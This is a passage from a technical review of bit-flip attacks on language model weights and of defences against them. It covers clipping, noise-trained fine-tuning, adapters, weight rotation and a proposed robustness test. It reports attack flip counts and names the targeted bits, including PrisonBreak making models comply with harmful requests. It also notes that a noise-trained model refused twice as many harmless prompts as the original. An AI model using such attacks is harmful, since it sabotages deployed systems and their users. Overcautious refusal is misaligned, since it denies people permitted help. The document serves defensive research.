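The 2026 *TFL* attack makes a model give chosen false answers. Guo and colleagues picked two questions, asking for the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. They made the models answer with another president and Mount Chimborazo, changing only the final layer:

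| Model | INT8 flips | bfloat16 flips | TriviaQA accuracy after attack (INT8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 7 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 14 | 36% |

The side effects may be larger than the paper suggests. After the *TFL* attack, all three models scored below the 71% to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA that Xu and colleagues measured for undamaged INT8 versions. Different test settings could explain part of the gap, since Qwen3-8B scored higher on GSM8K after the attack than Xu and colleagues measured before any attack. An operator might still notice the lower accuracy on factual questions.

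Plausible wrong answers took fewer flips to produce than absurd ones. In bfloat16, Qwen3-8B needed 4 flips to give both plausible wrong answers, but 32 to give the absurd answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon". The extra flips reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 81% to 60%. These counts are a rough guide at best because they come from only two target questions.

### Which results depend on the number format

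Only floating-point numbers can grow by a factor of $2^{128}$ after one flip, so the collapses from exponent flips are a risk for floating-point weights and possibly for the scale factors of integer models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that models recovered best from errors in quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and bfloat16. That ranking is for errors during calculation, so it may not hold for stored weights, where the same wrong value affects every token that uses it.

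Integer weights do not prevent the other attacks. One flip usually ruins an INT8 model, 50 flips can make it produce readable nonsense, and *TFL* needed almost the same number of flips in INT8 as in bfloat16. Galil and colleagues report that sign flips also break INT8 image classifiers, but their flip counts may not apply to two's complement weights. Changing 3 to −3 in that format takes seven bit flips, because flipping only the top bit would also change the magnitude. Galil and colleagues leave exponent flips in quantized models to future work.

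*LM-Fix* (2025), a paper on detecting bit flips in language models, found that the few single flips its detector missed were mostly in the least significant bits, across FP32, FP16, FP8 and INT8, and barely changed perplexity. A developer testing single flips can therefore concentrate on sign bits, exponent bits and the upper bits of integers, and should include scale factors and normalization weights.

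A defense against collapse should be compared with a baseline of one flip. For attacks that make the model give chosen answers, the baseline is 3 to 14 flips in the models tested so far, and the developer also needs to record how accurate the model remains on other questions. Even if a defense multiplied the number of flips needed for collapse by five, an attacker would need only 5, fewer than the 8 that GPUHammer produced on a graphics card.

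## Fine-tuning a large language model for bit-flip robustness

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning protects a large language model against deliberately chosen bit flips. The closest evidence comes from models trained to run on noisy analog chips. Those models kept most of their accuracy when every weight changed slightly. That result is encouraging for random errors, but it is weak evidence about a large change to one carefully chosen weight.

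Researchers who attack language models mostly consider defences other than fine-tuning. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that earlier defences focus on convolutional image classifiers or untargeted attacks. It proposes preventing the most critical bits from flipping, which assumes that the defender knows exactly which bits those are. Xu and colleagues did not test any hardening and concluded that more robust defences have yet to be developed.

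Coalson and Woo (2024) report in *PrisonBreak* that their attack makes models comply with harmful requests after 5 to 25 bit flips and stayed effective against the defences they evaluated. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips, so training may well affect how many flips it takes to make a model comply.

Cost is one reason for the lack of tests. *ReaLM* (2025), a paper on correcting calculation errors in language models, rates the scalability of fault-aware fine-tuning as low in a comparison of defences. *BitFlipScope* describes fine-tuning as costly and offers a way to repair damaged models without it.

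### Clipping and clustering

Clipping needs little new code, because the training program only has to limit the weights after each update. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) clipped the weights of Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B. They set the limit for each channel of a weight matrix at a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of that channel's weights. Clipping protected the models from analog noise better than adding noise during training did, and combining the two worked best.

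Stutz and colleagues also found that clipping produced most of the robustness gain in image classifiers, but in the language model it helps partly for a reason specific to analog chips. Clipping lets the smaller weights use more of the memory device's range, where noise is weaker relative to the signal.

In digital memory, clipping weights may not be enough to protect against flips chosen by an attacker. Guo and colleagues' single-flip attack kept every changed weight within its layer's existing range and still broke all seven models. Halving that range halves the largest possible change to a weight, but some activations in a language model are a hundred times larger than others, so a smaller change can still do serious damage. Tight limits could also reduce accuracy if the model relies on a few large weights.

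If clipping keeps every bfloat16 weight below 2 in magnitude, software could also treat the top exponent bit as 0 when it reads the weights. This would prevent the enormous values that exponent flips produce, but it would not protect against the in-range flips that Guo and colleagues used.

There appears to be no published attempt to use clustering on a language model. The penalty would be easy to add, but many language models have a separate step size for each channel or small group of weights. An outlier therefore enlarges the flips only within its own group, and shrinking it would achieve less. The developer would also have to calculate the penalty separately for each group. Reshaping billions of weights into two peaks could damage abilities that a short fine-tuning run can't restore.

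### Random bit errors at 8 billion weights

For a model with 8 billion weights stored as 8-bit integers, a bit error rate of 1% means

$$8\ \text{billion} \times 8 \times 0.01 = 640\ \text{million}$$

flips in every training step, including 80 million top-bit flips. The number is about 700 times that for SimpleNet at 2%, but the share of damaged weights is smaller, so size alone is not the problem. The harder question is whether a finished language model can still learn anything while so many of its weights are wrong.

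At a low error rate $p$, the mean squared change per 8-bit weight, in steps, is about

$$p\sum_{i=0}^{7}4^i = 21{,}845\,p .$$

At a bit-flip rate of 1%, the root-mean-square error is about 15 steps. In a layer whose weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical weight is about 32 steps from zero, so the errors would be nearly half as large as the weights. A language model trained without such errors would probably produce nonsense. Image classifiers learned to tolerate this rate when trained from scratch, but fine-tuning a finished language model would require a much lower rate, at least at first.

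In bfloat16, a bit-flip rate of 1% would flip the top exponent bit of 80 million weights. Each output of a layer with 4,096 inputs would depend on about 41 such weights, each with a magnitude of around $10^{36}$. Normalization then squares the outputs, the squares exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the forward pass fails. Lowering the rate doesn't solve this, because to expect fewer than one top exponent flip per step, the developer would need a rate below about one in 8 billion, which leaves only about 16 flips of any kind per step.

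Fine-tuning with injected bit flips in bfloat16 has to exclude flips of the top exponent bit. Even then, flipping a lower exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.004 into 1. Converting the model to 8-bit integers before fine-tuning avoids both problems, but the robustness gained applies only if the model also runs in that format.

Büchel and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on 20 billion tokens in 230 hours on 96 V100 graphics processors. By their comparison of the two chips, that equals about 3,700 hours on one newer A100. Scaling this up to 8 billion weights gives an estimate of about 7,700 A100-hours. The second pass, through the damaged model, doubles this to about 15,500, or ten days on 64 A100s.

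This estimate could be too high, because simulating analog hardware made their main calculations about three times slower. It could also be too low if recovering from bit flips takes more data. Their results improved strongly when they raised the training data from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, but not significantly beyond that, so a much shorter run may not be a fair test.

### What noise-trained language models show

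To prepare the models for analog chips, Büchel and colleagues added random noise to every weight during each forward pass. The noise had a standard deviation of 2–3% of the largest weight in the same channel. They computed gradients with the noise-free weights. They trained each model to reproduce the original model's outputs on text the original had generated, so they did not need the original training data.

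They then tested the models with noise measured on a real analog chip. The table compares their method with ordinary quantization-aware training, which rounds weights to 4 bits during training. The averages cover nine benchmarks:

| Model and training | Average, no noise | Average, noise | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.03% | 62.02% | 79.91% | 58.48% |
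| Phi-3-mini, clipping and noise | 68.44% | 66.22% | 76.19% | 71.35% |
| Phi-3-mini, quantization-aware | 65.70% | 60.58% | 69.90% | 60.10% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.49% | 35.68% | 45.79% | 22.59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, clipping and noise | 43.22% | 40.91% | 36.32% | 30.75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, quantization-aware | 40.24% | 37.92% | 26.99% | 20.91% |

Training with clipping and noise reduced the average loss under noise from 8.0 to 2.2 percentage points for Phi-3-mini and from 9.8 to 2.3 for Llama. This shows that developers can make a finished language model more tolerant of weight errors using less than 1% as much data as its original training. But even without noise, the retrained Llama scored 9.5 points lower on GSM8K than the original. Part of that drop may come from rounding the layers' inputs and outputs to 8 bits, which was not done in the original models.

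The training also changed how often the models refused requests. Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 82% to 73.3%, while the noise-trained version still refused 80.7% under noise. The noise-trained Llama became more cautious in general. Even without noise, it refused 16.4% of harmless prompts, twice as many as the original.

The training noise has a standard deviation of about 2.5 to 4 steps in an 8-bit weight. Flipping the top bit shifts the weight by 128 steps, at least 33 times that standard deviation, so training would practically never produce such a change. The noise causes the same mean squared change as a bit error rate of only 0.03–0.07%.

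Language models without any defence already tolerate random flips at the lower of these rates. Deng Liu and Song Chen, who developed *Rotated Robustness*, flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B in each of 1,000 trials. The model failed (perplexity above 100) in only 3.4% of trials. But flipping one particular bit raised its perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000.

That bit belongs to a weight whose measured input reached 141, the largest of the 3,584 inputs to its layer. Flipping the bit shifts the weight by 128 steps, which, multiplied by 141, changes one of the layer's outputs by about 18,000 steps. If the other inputs are around 1, random noise of 3 steps on all 3,584 weights typically changes the same output by only about 460 steps, because most of the noise cancels. The chosen flip therefore changes that output about 40 times as much as the noise does.

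Training with random flips would rarely expose the model to this particular error. If each step uses about a million tokens, training on 20 billion tokens takes about 20,000 steps. At an error rate of 0.03%, any given bit would flip in about 6 of those steps, always alongside millions of others. At 1%, it would flip in about 200, but training at that rate may ruin a finished model.

### Training only small adapters

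Low-rank adapters would reduce the resources needed for hardening. The developer freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and adapters of width 16, the developer trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

Researchers have tried adapters on analog hardware. *Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters* keeps the analog weights fixed, trains adapters outside the analog arrays, and tests this on BERT and LLaMA models. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) runs the adapters on analog arrays too, so they are subject to the same kinds of error as the weights they are meant to correct. Neither paper appears to include deliberately chosen bit flips.

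An adapter can compensate for errors present during training, but it can't reduce how much a future flip changes a frozen weight. To limit the damage, it would have to reduce the large inputs to that weight or make later layers tolerate the error. Adapters often use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which give the attacker new exponent bits to target unless the developer merges the adapter into the main weights before quantizing.

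### Chosen errors, recoded outputs and sensitive bits

Training against adversarially chosen flips directly addresses the real threat, but it takes far more compute. Training the 8-billion-weight model this way would take about 85,000 A100-hours if each step used ten rounds of attack and a final gradient, as in Stutz and colleagues' method.

Even that attack might miss the worst single flips. Guo and colleagues' search for them takes tens of minutes, so running it before each of 20,000 steps would take more than a year. A more practical approach would be to search occasionally, keep a collection of harmful flips, and apply a few of them at each step. The developer would have to refresh the collection often, because updating the model creates new weak bits.

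Output codes would need more redesign. Llama-3.1-8B chooses among 128,256 tokens, so Hadamard codes would need 131,072 positions. The final layer would be about 2% larger, but the developer would have to train its 537 million weights from scratch.

The L1 loss used for image classifiers would also remove useful information, because a sentence can continue in several ways, while an image usually has one correct label. If one word has a probability of 60% and two others have 30% and 10%, the L1 loss pushes every output towards the code for the first word, and the information about the other two is lost. A squared loss would avoid this, because its best outputs are the average of the three codes, weighted by probability.

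Codes might help most against attacks on the final layer, such as the *TFL* attack by Guo and colleagues, but they would offer little protection against flips in early layers that ruin every answer. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* calls one earlier defence against targeted attacks unsuitable for language-model agents because it relies on changing the structure of a convolutional network.

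Retraining the most sensitive parts looks more practical, because finding them is no longer the main obstacle. For Qwen3-14B, Guo and colleagues' search cut the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569, which makes it feasible to repeat the search after each round of fine-tuning.

It is less clear what to retrain. Liu and Chen traced three single-flip failures in three models, and in each case the flipped weight's input was among the largest 0.3% in its layer. If this holds more widely, penalizing very large activations during fine-tuning might protect many weights at once, whereas retraining one weight leaves its neighbours exposed to the same large input. This hypothesis still needs to be tested under attack.

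### Rotating the weights instead of retraining them

*Rotated Robustness* reduces the effect of large activations without any training. It multiplies a layer's inputs $X$ by a matrix $Q$ and its weights $W$ by the transpose of $Q$. Since $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, the output stays the same apart from rounding:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W) .$$

The rotation spreads each large input over many channels, so no single weight is multiplied by all of it. Spreading an input of 141 evenly over 2,048 channels leaves about 3.1 in each, which cuts its contribution to the damage from one flip by a factor of 45. Liu and Chen measure the inputs on sample text and mix the largest ones most thoroughly. They rotate the weights once in advance, but the inputs must be rotated each time the model runs.

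They ran BFA's search separately on each version of eight models with 8-bit weights. The table shows how many flips it took to raise perplexity above 100. QuaRot is an existing rotation method designed to improve quantization:

| Model | No defence | QuaRot | *Rotated Robustness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 2–18 | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 2–18 | 43 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2–18 | 80 | 99 |
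| Five models with 1 to 14 billion weights | 2–18 | More than 100 | More than 100 |

The range in the second column covers all eight models. For the five largest, BFA needed at least five times as many flips with either rotation as without one. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B with *Rotated Robustness* had a perplexity of 5.31, compared with 5.18 for the undefended model before any flips.

These results probably overstate the protection, because BFA is not the best attack on language models. It needed at least two flips on every undefended model, even though Liu and Chen had found single flips that ruined three of them. They also calculated that reproducing the known failure in the rotated Qwen2.5-7B would take 6,133 flips. But an attacker would look for a new weak bit instead, and they note that other attacks might need fewer flips. Their tests exclude flips in normalization weights, scale factors,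 embeddings and the stored rotation data.

Liu and Chen avoid retraining because it requires further optimization of very large models and may reduce their accuracy. But rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2–14.1% and the generation of each token by 0.5–9.8%. A service with 1,000 graphics processors would need about 50 more to make up for a 5% slowdown. In 13 days, the extra processors would use as much processor time as the estimated 15,500 hours of training with random flips. For a heavily used model, retraining could therefore take less processor time than rotation in the long run, if it worked.

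Rotation also shows why a test with random noise can't replace a test with chosen flips. It is the best-supported defence against chosen flips, but a developer would have rejected it if they had judged it by Büchel and colleagues' test of SpinQuant, another quantization method based on rotation. Under analog noise, Phi-3-mini quantized with SpinQuant scored between 28.71% and 43.68%, well below the original model's 62.02%. SpinQuant also rounds the weights to 4 bits, which may explain much of the loss.

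### A test that would settle whether the gains carry over

A useful test would include Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which cover two sizes and two model families. The developer would fine-tune several versions of each model on the same data, using no hardening, clipping alone, clipping with random flips, and clipping with chosen flips. Other versions would use *Rotated Robustness* alone and together with the best training method. The version without hardening is needed for comparison because ordinary fine-tuning can also change which bits are weak.

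Each version should run with 8-bit integer weights and in bfloat16, and the attacker should be free to flip any stored parameter, including scale factors and normalization weights. The attacks need different flip budgets because their goals differ:

| Attack | Goal | Flip budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' single-flip search, repeated | Collapse | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| BFA | Collapse | 8, 25, 100, 500 |
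| Xu and colleagues | Readable wrong answers | 20, 50, 100, 200 |
| *TFL* | Chosen false answers | 4, 14, 50, 200 |
| Coalson and Woo | Compliance with harmful requests | 5, 25, 100 |

These budgets start near the number of flips needed to damage an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell sharply at 20 flips. As with image classifiers, every attack should run a new search on the hardened weights, and the model should be judged by the fewest flips that any attack needs.

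Before and after each attack, the developer would measure knowledge with MMLU, maths with GSM8K, how well the model follows instructions, and how often it refuses harmful and harmless prompts. The full benchmarks are better than samples of 100 questions, which can't reliably detect a loss of one or two percentage points.

Long answers need a separate test. An ordinary language model can't change a token once it has produced it, so errors can build up over a page of text, and a short multiple-choice test could miss them. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which finalize tokens later, withstand 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary ones.

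A reasonable standard for success would be that no attack causes collapse within GPUHammer's 8 flips, and that average accuracy without flips falls by no more than two points. If a hardened model withstands BFA but still fails after one flip from Guo and colleagues' search, the training has only kept BFA from finding the model's weak bits. If clipping alone works as well as clipping with injected flips, developers can skip the second pass.

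The cheapest first step is to run the single-flip search on Büchel and colleagues' noise-trained Llama-3.2-1B. They have published their code, and each search should take less than an hour. If one flip still ruins the model, training with small random noise is not enough, and larger experiments should focus on chosen flips and large activations.
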